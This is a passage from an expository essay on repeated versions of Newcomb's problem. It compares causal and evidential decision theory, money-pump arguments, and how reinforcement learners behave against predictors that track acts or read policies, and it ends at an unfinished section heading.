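Neal describes a predictor that relies on other people's rounds. It sorts players into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, and looks up how often people in each category have taken one box. Each player's choice then becomes part of the data for later players. One-boxing would cost the player $1,000 and slightly improve strangers' prospects, so it would be a kind of charity. Neal rules out this motive too, and reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 but thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem.

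So Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis may well be true of some one-boxers, who half-consciously treat the choice as one of many. But it doesn't answer a one-boxer who accepts that this is the only round and still wants to be among the people who find the million, since EDT gives that person an argument that doesn't depend on future rounds.

Symmetry between two payoff-maximisers also does not fully explain the predictor's success. If all rational players act alike, a predictor can be right about them by making the same forecast every time, and EDT, like CDT, two-boxes against such a predictor. Neal similarly argues that perfectly rational players would all choose the same way, which would make the predictor's job trivial. He thinks much of the predictor's skill must lie in telling which method of deciding, rational or not, each player will use.

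#### Does the predictor have payoffs?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If one-boxing counts as cooperating for the player, filling the box counts as cooperating for the predictor. But a predictor that only wants to be right does better by filling the box when it faces a one-boxer, so defecting is not always its best move. It also gains no more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, because correctly predicting two-boxing is just as good as correctly predicting one-boxing.

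Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the assumption of predictability applies to both players rather than only one. Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, concludes that only some versions qualify as prisoner's dilemmas. In those versions, both the predictor and the player would prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

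Suppose the predictor values a correct forecast of one-boxing at 2, a correct forecast of two-boxing at 1 and a mistake at 0. The player still does better by taking both boxes, whatever the forecast. The predictor knows this and leaves the box empty, so both end up worse off than if the player had one-boxed and the predictor had forecast it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game with this structure a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because only one side has a dominant act and the other has to infer what that side will do.

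The case for one-boxing under indefinite repetition turns out not to need even this much. Take a predictor who only wants to be right, and who fills the box until the first time the player takes both and never again afterwards. A player who one-boxes forever gets M in every round, worth M/(1 − d) in total. A player who takes both from now on gets M + T today and T in each later round, worth M + T + dT/(1 − d). One-boxing is at least as good when

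d × M ≥ T

which is the condition for the copying predictor with q = 1, apart from the tie. The predictor has no reason to deviate either, since it is right every time. In this respect Schmidt-Petri's conclusion survives the doubts about his model.

It is also an equilibrium for the predictor to leave the box empty in every round and the player to always take both boxes, since each is then making the best reply to the other. By the folk theorem, there are many equilibria in between. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation can take any value from 0 to 1. According to game theory, then, one-boxing *can* be rational in an indefinitely repeated game, but whether it is depends on how the predictor responds to the player's record. If the predictor never fills the box, a player who always one-boxes gets nothing.

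*A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* also treats the predictor as a player but assumes very little about its payoffs. It measures the chooser's confidence in the predictor as a probability about the order of moves. A risk-neutral chooser takes one box if that confidence is above a threshold and both if it is below. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about who in effect moves first, and the argument does not need repeated rounds. However, anyone certain that the boxes are already fixed is below the threshold by assumption, and the original problem was about a chooser with that certainty.

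### Predictors with longer memories

A predictor could also go by how often the player has one-boxed in the past. Suppose it looks at the last n choices, reads them without error, and fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing among them. One more act of one-boxing raises that probability by 1/n in each of the next n rounds, so the gain is

(M/n) × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

With no discounting the gain is M for every n. A longer memory makes each choice count for less, but for proportionately longer. With discounting, long memories weaken the incentive, because more of the reward comes late. These are the figures for the small game with d = 0.9, where one-boxing costs $1:

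| Memory (rounds) | Rise in the chance of a full box, per round | Discounted gain from one-boxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points | $9.00 | One box |
| 10 | 10 points | $5.86 | One box |
| 50 | 2 points | $1.79 | One box |
| 100 | 1 point | $0.90 | Both |

The switch comes between 89 and 90 rounds. In the standard game it would come at about 9,000.

A longer memory also makes the player start taking both boxes earlier. With a memory of 25 rounds and no discounting, one-boxing in the small game adds $0.40 to each remaining round, up to 25 of them. The player needs three such rounds to recover the $1 given up by one-boxing, and so takes both boxes in the last three rounds rather than only in the last one.

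If the predictor uses the player's whole record, early choices matter most, because they shift the share of one-boxing while the record is short and then stay in the record. In a small game of 1,000 rounds with no discounting, the best plan is to one-box for 904 rounds and take both boxes in the remaining 96. If the game has no fixed end but d is 0.9, the player should one-box for roughly the first 80 rounds and take both boxes from then on, still benefiting from the early one-boxing as its share of the record slowly falls.

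If the predictor forecasts whichever act has been more common, a choice affects later predictions only if it can change the majority. When the predictor uses the last three rounds, a player can repeat the pattern one box, one box, both. Any three consecutive choices then include two of one box, so the closed box is always full, and the player averages $10.33 a round, compared with $10 for someone who always takes one box. When the predictor uses the last 101 rounds, the player needs to take one box in only 51 of every 101 and averages about $10.50, while the predictor is right barely more than half the time.

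The same rule can keep a player with a bad record taking both boxes. With a memory of 101 rounds, someone who has always taken both would have to one-box 51 times, finding nothing each time, before the box was full. With no discounting and a long game ahead, this is worth doing. With d = 0.9, it means giving up almost $10 in present value for a benefit worth less than 50 cents, so the player goes on taking both, even though a player with the same preferences and a better record would be finding full boxes.

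## Rounds predicted from the player's policy

Now suppose that nothing the player does during the game can reach the predictor. Before the first of 100 rounds, it studies the player and works out what their policy will produce in each round. It then prepares 100 closed boxes, and makes a mistake about one round in ten. The mistakes are independent of each other. (If the predictor could misread the player once and for all, the first box would give away the contents of the others.)

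With the standard prizes, a player who always one-boxes can expect 90 full boxes, or $90 million. A player who always two-boxes can expect 10 full boxes and another $1,000 in every round, which makes $10.1 million. Luck won't close the difference, since the standard deviation is only three boxes. The table adds what each player would have earned by behaving differently once the boxes were ready:

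| | Boxes prepared for a one-boxer (90 full) | Boxes prepared for a two-boxer (10 full) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing throughout | $90 million | $10 million |
| Two-boxing throughout | $90.1 million | $10.1 million |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the player compares $90 million from one-boxing with $10.1 million from two-boxing, at least if the player can't tell from self-knowledge what the predictor saw. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the player compares the amounts within a column, where two-boxing pays $100,000 more. Repetition doesn't change this, since the choice in one round doesn't affect the box in later rounds.

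### The argument from riches

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price put the argument behind this taunt in four steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
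4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Defenders of CDT can accept the figures and still reject that conclusion. Adding a premise that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return does not help. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that "expected return" here is the EDT value, so the premise assumes what is in dispute. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers end up richer and the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

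Wells then offers a rival explanation, using the example of an observer who fills the closed box for people with blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed player takes only that box and a green-eyed player takes both. The blue-eyed player becomes far richer because of eye colour, and could have had another $1,000 a month by taking both boxes. Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same kind of reason. They tend to have whatever property the predictor looks for, so their closed box more often contains a million.

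A one-boxer can answer that eye colour is unrelated to how people choose, whereas this predictor looks at the player's way of choosing. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the act of one-boxing earns any money once the boxes are ready. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe proposes that a fair comparison of long runs should give both players the same share of full boxes. In the table above, that means comparing the two players within a column.

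Lewis gave the best-known reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers, and he called the outcome a standoff. If a predictor announced that he would leave a million for anyone he expected to make the choice that EDT considers irrational, the announcement would make that choice good evidence of a million, and EDT would then recommend it. This holds whether the choice is one-boxing or two-boxing. Nobody can carry out such a policy, so a follower of EDT never has to admit that what they call irrationality will foreseeably pay.

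In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) objects to the idea that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Greene thinks that if rationality is about the effects of acts, defenders of CDT should accept that rational players end up poorer.

But Greene doesn't think the riches vindicate EDT either, because its success does not generalise. If players can see into both boxes before choosing, followers of EDT and CDT alike take both, and most of them get $1,000 if the predictor is accurate. Someone whose theory recommends one-boxing even then could direct the taunt at both groups.

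Greene traces the dispute to a choice between two experiments. One varies the act and holds the forecast constant, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. The other varies the player's decision theory before the predictor examines the player, and theories that recommend one-boxing earn more. Greene favours the second experiment and calls theories that pass it "success-first". The test excludes rewards given simply for holding a particular theory. It also cannot assess a player's theory if the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, because the theory could not have affected the forecast.

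#### Games in which EDT earns less

Wells designed a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which brings no benefit. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box, then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player not to pay, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the player to pay. Otherwise the predictor sets it at random. The player can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

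Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying is a sure sign of the cheque and is worth $3,000 under EDT, while not paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and not paying is worth −$4,000. A follower of EDT who looks will therefore pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off. Because they foresee this, they prefer to spend $2,000 on not looking and then take the box for free, which loses $1,000 a game on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

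Ahmed calls the comparison unfair because the two players start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that players of Newcomb's problem also start with different evidence, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference disqualifies Wells's game, it also disqualifies the argument from riches.

Weatherson adds a signalling game in which followers of EDT average 42 units of utility and followers of Gallow's version of CDT average 127. The two theories differ only on what to do when a coin lands tails. But if one prize is lowered from 400 to below 60, EDT's followers average more, even though the player can win that prize only when the coin lands heads. So the average wealth of a theory's followers can depend on something irrelevant to the choice in dispute. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who cites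 that wealth as support for EDT in particular. It is a smaller problem for theories that evaluate whole policies, and Weatherson leaves open whether their defenders can use the argument.

### What a long record teaches

A follower of CDT who two-boxes for 100 rounds will find about 10 full boxes. They can then estimate the predictor's accuracy about two-boxers at 90%, give or take three points, and expect about $101,000 from the next round. But this does not affect their choice, since two-boxing is $1,000 better however accurate the predictor is.

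They could also experiment with a policy that included one-boxing in some rounds, and they would find a full box in about nine out of ten of those rounds. A learner that went by average payoffs would conclude that one-boxing pays more, but a follower of CDT would reason that the predictor filled those boxes because it had foreseen the experiment.

All this assumes the player is certain that they cannot influence the contents. Suppose instead that they give probability c to the hypothesis that their act determines the contents, with the same 90% reliability. If the hypothesis is true, one-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing, and if it is false, $1,000 less. CDT then recommends one-boxing when c is above 1/800.

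The record alone does not raise c, because an accurate predictor and a hidden influence would both match the player's choices 90% of the time. Choosing by a last-minute coin toss would be more informative. If the matches continued at 90%, the player would have to consider a predictor that tracks the act itself, or a trick. Neal cites a 2004 paper by McKay, who wondered whether a player facing a perfect record might suspect an influence on the past, but turned to the possibility of cheating instead.

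Neal recommends one-boxing for a different reason when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, so the player could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the contents of the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing, assuming that the simulation cares what the original receives. He thinks a less accurate predictor could rely on ordinary statistical patterns, and in that case he recommends two-boxing.

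### Binding oneself before the forecasts

CDT's recommendation is different if the predictor hasn't yet examined the player. Suppose the player can sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 every time they take both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave them $1,000 worse off per round than one-boxing, so CDT would recommend one-boxing, and the predictor would foresee this and fill about 90 boxes. Signing before the examination raises the player's expected winnings from $10.1 million to $90 million, so a player who follows CDT would pay up to $79.9 million for the contract. Once the boxes are ready, signing would only cost the player $100,000 in lost small prizes.

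A player who commits to a policy may do better by sometimes two-boxing than by always one-boxing. If the predictor forecasts the player's more likely act, a player who one-boxes with probability 0.51 finds as many full boxes as one who always one-boxes. They also collect the small prize in 49% of rounds on average, which adds $49,000 over 100 rounds. A predictor can remove this advantage by filling the box with a probability equal to the player's probability of one-boxing.

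Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that most decision theorists do not count this change of advice against CDT. Only a commitment made before the forecast causes full boxes. EDT's advice changes similarly when the player can look inside the closed box. Wells calculates that, at 90% accuracy, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking before choosing, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

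Some philosophers have tried to get the benefits of binding oneself without a contract. David Gauthier proposed that a person should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but he did not say which earlier time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to a resolution they have actually made. Greene objects that this does not help players who first hear of the predictor when they see the boxes, since they had no chance to make a resolution.

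Christopher Meacham's version uses hypothetical commitments instead. The player does what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence. Greene finds a difficulty here too. If the predictor made its forecast at noon on a certain day, whether binding helps depends on whether that moment has passed, and it is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should give to that. Greene thinks functional decision theory might avoid the difficulty because it does not depend on the order of events.

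### Ahmed's sequential principle

In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses sequences of choices to attack the usual case for two-boxing. That case relies on a principle he calls "could have done better", which forbids choosing an act that you know makes you worse off than some alternative you can identify. He argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a sequential version, which forbids any sequence of choices that you know makes you worse off than another sequence you can identify.

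CDT respects the sequential principle in the plain game of 100 rounds, because no other sequence of choices beats two-boxing in every round once the boxes' contents are fixed. It violates the principle in a game that Ahmed calls Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The player is almost certain that the predictor foresaw their choice.

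| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-boxing, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-boxing, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-boxing, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When it is time to bet, CDT recommends betting on "right". A player who foresees this bet should one-box if they think the predictor expected one-boxing, which brings $125 rather than $25. If they think it expected two-boxing, they should two-box, which brings $25 rather than −$75. CDT therefore leads to one of the two sequences that include a bet on "right". But each is $50 worse, in both columns, than the sequence with the opposite choice and the opposite bet. Ahmed concludes that a defender of CDT must reject the sequential principle, which leaves the original principle without support.

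Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, rejects the sequential principle and keeps the original one. In his view, asking whether someone "could have done better" is asking whether they made the most of their situation, and at any moment a person controls only their present choice. Their later choices are like someone else's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

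Schwarz admits it is puzzling that CDT gives different advice when the two decisions are made together, since the player learns nothing between the choice and the bet and wants the same thing throughout. He again explains the difference in terms of control, because only someone who makes both decisions at once can change both.

The violation of the principle doesn't actually make the player poorer. Schwarz's preferred form of CDT recommends one-boxing and then betting on "right", which brings about $125. If the player had to choose the whole sequence at once, CDT would leave them undecided between the two sequences with a bet on "wrong", and he values that state at $75. It is hard to see a sequence as a failure of rationality merely because it breaks a principle, if keeping to the principle would cost $50. (Neal doubts that the game could exist at all without something as fantastic as thought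 simulation.)

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer on which CDT does lose money. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate, and the buyer can't randomise in a way she can't foresee.

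Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average. The box costs $1, so he loses an average of $0.25 by buying it, and EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the probabilities the buyer has before taking his own choice into account. The seller leaves a box empty only if she expected him to buy it, and she can't have expected him to buy both. The two probabilities of an empty box therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one box is no more than 50% likely to be empty. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

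Over 100 such offers, the seller can expect to make $25. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that the million was never within their reach, but this buyer could have kept his dollar. (A version of the unequal-opportunity reply still applies, because a person who always declines probably has two full boxes in front of them. They leave with nothing, however, which is more than the buyer can expect.)

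The scheme also works with less than 75% accuracy. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One of the boxes is still worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, while the seller pays out only $0.945 on average for each dollar she takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that most people are predictable enough for this. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

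Their two-step version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that he can cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. He predicts that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, at an expected loss of $0.25, so CDT recommends paying to cancel. He loses the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call an arrangement that guarantees such a loss a Dutch book.

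Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't bind himself on Monday to a plan for Tuesday. If he could, he would have no reason to pay the $0.20, and so would avoid the certain loss. He might still lose money on average, because by Monday the contents no longer depend on what he does, and under CDT he expects a profit from buying the box he thinks is more likely to be full. If he could bind himself before Sunday, under CDT he would prefer committing to buy nothing over committing to buy either box, and he would avoid the expected loss as well.

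#### Replies on behalf of CDT

Standard CDT never requires the buyer to randomise, because it never rates tossing a coin above buying the box that already looks best. A defender might reply that he could still choose a box by tossing a fair coin. If the seller can't foresee the result, he finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But the seller can punish randomising by removing all the money when she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, and CDT goes back to recommending a direct purchase. A computer program that follows CDT may also have no source of randomness, in which case a seller who has read its code can predict it perfectly.

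Another reply is that decisions at different times involve different points of view, as when CDT recommends binding oneself before a forecast and two-boxing after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the forecast explains the change of view in that case, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

They also consider a modified CDT that recommends following the plan it would have preferred at the start. Buying nothing is better than paying to cancel, so a player who follows this theory avoids the certain loss. The theory still recommends buying a box when there is only one decision, and its advice can depend on trivial details. Suppose that a player decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, a predictor scans them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The modified theory recommends one-boxing because the sequence starts with the peppermint decision,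 before the scan, but it would recommend two-boxing if there were no peppermint.

The modification that does best on these cases replaces the buyer's single probability distribution with several, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. The buyer judges each option by its worst result across them. Each purchase has a negative worst case, so he declines. An agent who follows this rule still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution and so in the worst case too.

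#### Stable beliefs about one's own choice

Some defenders of CDT deny that it recommends buying a box. They require a choice to be ratifiable, which means that it remains the best one after the player takes into account that they are going to make it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. None of the three options in the seller's offer is ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure he will take the first box should expect the money to be in the second, and a buyer who is sure he will decline should expect money in both.

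Schwarz argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the buyer should therefore remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can foresee his indecision but not how he will resolve it, each box is equally likely to hold the money. The undecided buyer can then expect a profit of $0.50, like the buyer with the coin, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

This depends on what the seller can predict. If her forecasts track the box he finally takes, that box is still empty three times in four, and being undecided has an expected value of −$0.25. Either box looks better than that until he settles on it, so he has no stable state. Schwarz says that buying nothing then seems intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who thought that rationality offers no guidance here. *Dicing with death*, another post on his blog, raises the possibility of an extra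 rule for choosing between unstable states.

The characters in Gallow's dialogue run into the same difficulty. They have to choose a black or a white door, and a predictor with 80% accuracy has put $100 behind the door it expects them not to choose. Chloe finds that the more she leans towards one door, the better the other looks, until she is evenly divided. She values this state at $50 because she assumes the predictor knows only her strategy. Her one-boxing friend values it at $20 because they know the predictor is right 80% of the time about the door they actually open.

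Requiring stable beliefs doesn't prevent every certain loss. In another of Gallow's games, which Schwarz also discusses, a player takes box A, B or C and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C or C for A). A predictor has foreseen both decisions. It has put nothing in the box it expects the player to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one before. Whichever box the player has taken, the next one is worth $100 more, so CDT recommends paying for the exchange. This advice is stable because even a player who is sure they will exchange expects to be $40 better off by doing so.

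With a perfect predictor, a follower of CDT ends up with an empty box and loses $60. A follower of EDT keeps their original box, which is also empty, and loses nothing. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem because the predictor gives the two players different boxes from the start. The follower of CDT starts with the box containing the debt, and would have lost $100 by keeping it.

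## A player who learns by trial and reward

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. It can start without knowing the payoffs or how the predictor works. A very simple one can play the box game by tracking its average reward from one-boxing and its average reward from two-boxing. In each round it picks the act with the higher average with probability 0.9 and explores by picking the other act with probability 0.1. Without exploration, a learner whose first few closed boxes happened to be empty might never try one-boxing again. Computer scientists call this learner ε-greedy, where ε (here 0.1) is the exploration rate.

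Experts seem to disagree about what such a learner does when Newcomb's problem repeats. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, has written that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box. But *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, proves that learners of this general kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act the policy uses is best given that the player follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is two-boxing. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the predictor.

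### When the forecast tracks the act

In the small game with an act-tracking predictor of accuracy α, the learner's average payoff over many rounds tends to 10α dollars for one-boxing and 11 − 10α dollars for two-boxing. With α = 0.8 these are $8 and $3, so the learner comes to one-box, except when it explores. One-boxing averages more whenever α is above 0.55, which is the break-even accuracy for evidential decision theory (EDT).

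The learner averages its payoffs over the rounds in which it one-boxed. This gives the same result as EDT's formula, which also conditions on one-boxing, without the learner having to work out a conditional probability. Exploration doesn't distort the average, because the predictor forecasts exploratory choices as accurately as any others.

Learning can be slow near the threshold. At α = 0.56, the average payoffs of the two acts tend to $5.60 and $5.40, but individual payoffs typically differ from these averages by about $5. If the learner explores in one round out of ten, it may need tens of thousands of rounds to identify reliably which act pays more on average.

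*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an early experiment that tested unmodified learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem where the choice was whether to make a repair. The algorithms learned to make the choice with the higher expected utility.

Kosoy's claim fits this kind of game. She describes causation as running from the learner's action to a hidden state, and from that state to what the learner observes. A learner can't distinguish a box whose contents its action causes from one filled by a predictor that tracks the learner's acts, because in both cases the contents vary with the act, even when the act is exploratory.

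### When the forecast goes by the policy

A policy-reading predictor knows the learner's current probability of one-boxing, p, but not which rounds will be exploratory. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the small payoffs and a predictor of this type. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

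p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

which is 0.2 + 0.6p when α = 0.8. The learner's prospects then depend on its policy as follows:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Chance of a full box | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $8.00 | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.9 | 74% | $7.40 | $8.40 | $7.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 0.1 | 26% | $2.60 | $3.60 | $3.50 |
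| 0 | 20% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

A patient learner could keep p fixed until it has measured the average earnings of both acts accurately, then shift p slightly towards the better act and measure again from scratch. It would always shift towards two-boxing, because two-boxing earns $1 more at every policy. Each shift would look like an improvement, but the learner's income would fall from $7.50 a round at p = 0.9 to $3 at p = 0.

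In 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9, an act-tracking predictor and a policy-reading predictor can fill exactly the same number of boxes, about 740. They differ in the 100 rounds in which the learner explores by taking both boxes. In those rounds, the act-tracking predictor fills about 20 boxes and the policy-reading predictor fills about 74.

Bell and colleagues give a similar example with self-driving cars. Suppose a car experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The experiment might favour careful driving because there are fewer accidents on careful days. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they may cut them off more often, which would remove some of the advantage. The experiment doesn't capture this response to the policy because it measures only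 the effect of a day's driving style.

Their version of Newcomb's problem also uses a predictor that reads the player's policy. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. Two-boxing therefore pays 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, but a player who always one-boxes gets 10 a round and a player who always two-boxes gets 5.

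In a footnote they distinguish this from the more usual version, in which the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the player can't randomise unpredictably. They say one can model the usual version as a Markov decision process, the standard kind of problem in reinforcement learning, where payoffs depend on the situation and the act but not directly on the policy. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can work out its probabilities.

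So Kosoy's claim is right about the first predictor, and the theorem about ratifiable policies applies to the second. Kosoy also thinks that ordinary learners fail in some games with a predictor, such as repeated blackmail and coin-toss games.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem about ratifiable policies has three conditions. The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that its chance of choosing an act that doesn't have the highest estimated value shrinks towards zero. Its policy must converge, and its estimates must become accurate if the policy converges. For standard learning rules, the estimates become accurate only if payoffs vary continuously with the policy, the learning rates are suitable, and the learner never stops exploring, though it may explore less and less often.

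The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the learner settles on always one-boxing in the small game with α = 0.8. Its average payoff for one-boxing approaches $8. Because it keeps exploring, its average payoff for two-boxing approaches $9. Eventually the two-boxing average will stay higher, so a learner that favours the higher average will switch to two-boxing, which contradicts the assumption that it settled on one-boxing.

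A learner that stops exploring could keep one-boxing, because it would never find out that two-boxing pays $1 more. Bell and colleagues show that all the acts such a learner continues to use must still be equally good, a weaker condition that any policy using only one act satisfies.

Even this weaker condition can rule out the best policy. In one example game with two acts, the first always pays 1 more than the second, but both payoffs drop steeply as the player's probabilities move away from an even split. The best policy uses the first act with probability 0.505. No learner of this kind can settle there, because it would learn that the first act pays more and use it more often.

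#### Games in which learners never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the payoffs and what happens next vary continuously with the policy. They hold the environment's response to a policy fixed and ask which policies would be best against it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is a best reply to the response it produces. In the small game, taking both boxes is the best reply to any fixed chance of a full box, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

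A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In a story by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. Suppose Death reads the man's policy, and avoiding him is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 0.5. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

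An ε-greedy learner can't settle on an even mix of the two cities, because it always favours one. While it stays in Damascus with probability 0.9, the average reward is 1 for staying and 9 for fleeing. Fleeing soon has the higher average in the learner's records, so it starts to favour Aleppo, until the same thing happens there and it switches back. Its overall average is only 1.8 whichever city it favours.

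A softmax learner can do better. It is more likely to choose the act with the higher estimate, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours that act. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax learners in a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the learners reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

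Slow cooling doesn't help in every game. In the Repellor Problem, which has three acts, the only ratifiable policy is to mix all three equally. If the learner leans slightly towards one act, that act tends to look better and the learner leans further. There is a proof that softmax learners almost surely never settle in this game.

They also simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. Five ε-greedy learners kept changing their favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. They suspect that even the overall share of each move never settles, but they have no proof.

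### A learner that keeps going back to one-boxing

Policies that never settle also matter in Newcomb's problem, because the theorem doesn't show that every learner drifts to two-boxing against a policy-reading predictor. The patient learner does so because it measures the payoffs again after every change of policy. The ε-greedy learner from the start of this section instead keeps one average for each act over its whole history, which can change the outcome.

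Suppose that it favours two-boxing for its first 100 rounds. Then a few lucky full boxes put the average for one-boxing ahead, and it favours one-boxing for the next 900. With α = 0.8, these are the averages to expect:

| | First 100 rounds | Next 900 rounds | All 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when one-boxing | $2.60 | $7.40 | $7.34 |
| Average when two-boxing | $3.60 | $8.40 | $6.00 |

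Two-boxing earns $1 more in each period, but one-boxing earns $1.34 more overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group is reversed when the groups are combined. Half of the two-boxing happened in the first period, when most boxes were empty, while almost all of the one-boxing happened in the second, when most were full. The learner created a correlation between its acts and the contents of the box by changing its policy.

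The advantage doesn't last, because exploratory two-boxing continues to earn $8.40. After about 3,450 rounds the average for two-boxing catches up and the learner switches to it. The predictor then starts leaving most boxes empty, which soon pulls that average down, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. In the long run the learner favours one-boxing in about 97% of rounds and averages $7.38 a round. As the exploration rate falls towards zero, that share rises towards 100%.

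This is consistent with the theorem because the policy never settles. Bell and colleagues also prove theorems about how often a learner uses each act in the long run, and these allow the same outcome. An act can look better whenever the learner explores it and still be rare if it does badly once the learner adopts it. Here, two-boxing earns $9 when the learner usually one-boxes, but only $3 when it usually two-boxes.

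The learner can also settle on always two-boxing. If it has favoured two-boxing for more than about 97% of its history, two-boxing has the higher average and the learner keeps choosing it, so early luck can decide which policy it ends up with. A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly should behave more like the patient learner and drift towards two-boxing, because it changes its policy too gradually to maintain the correlation.

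### Can the predictor foresee exploration?

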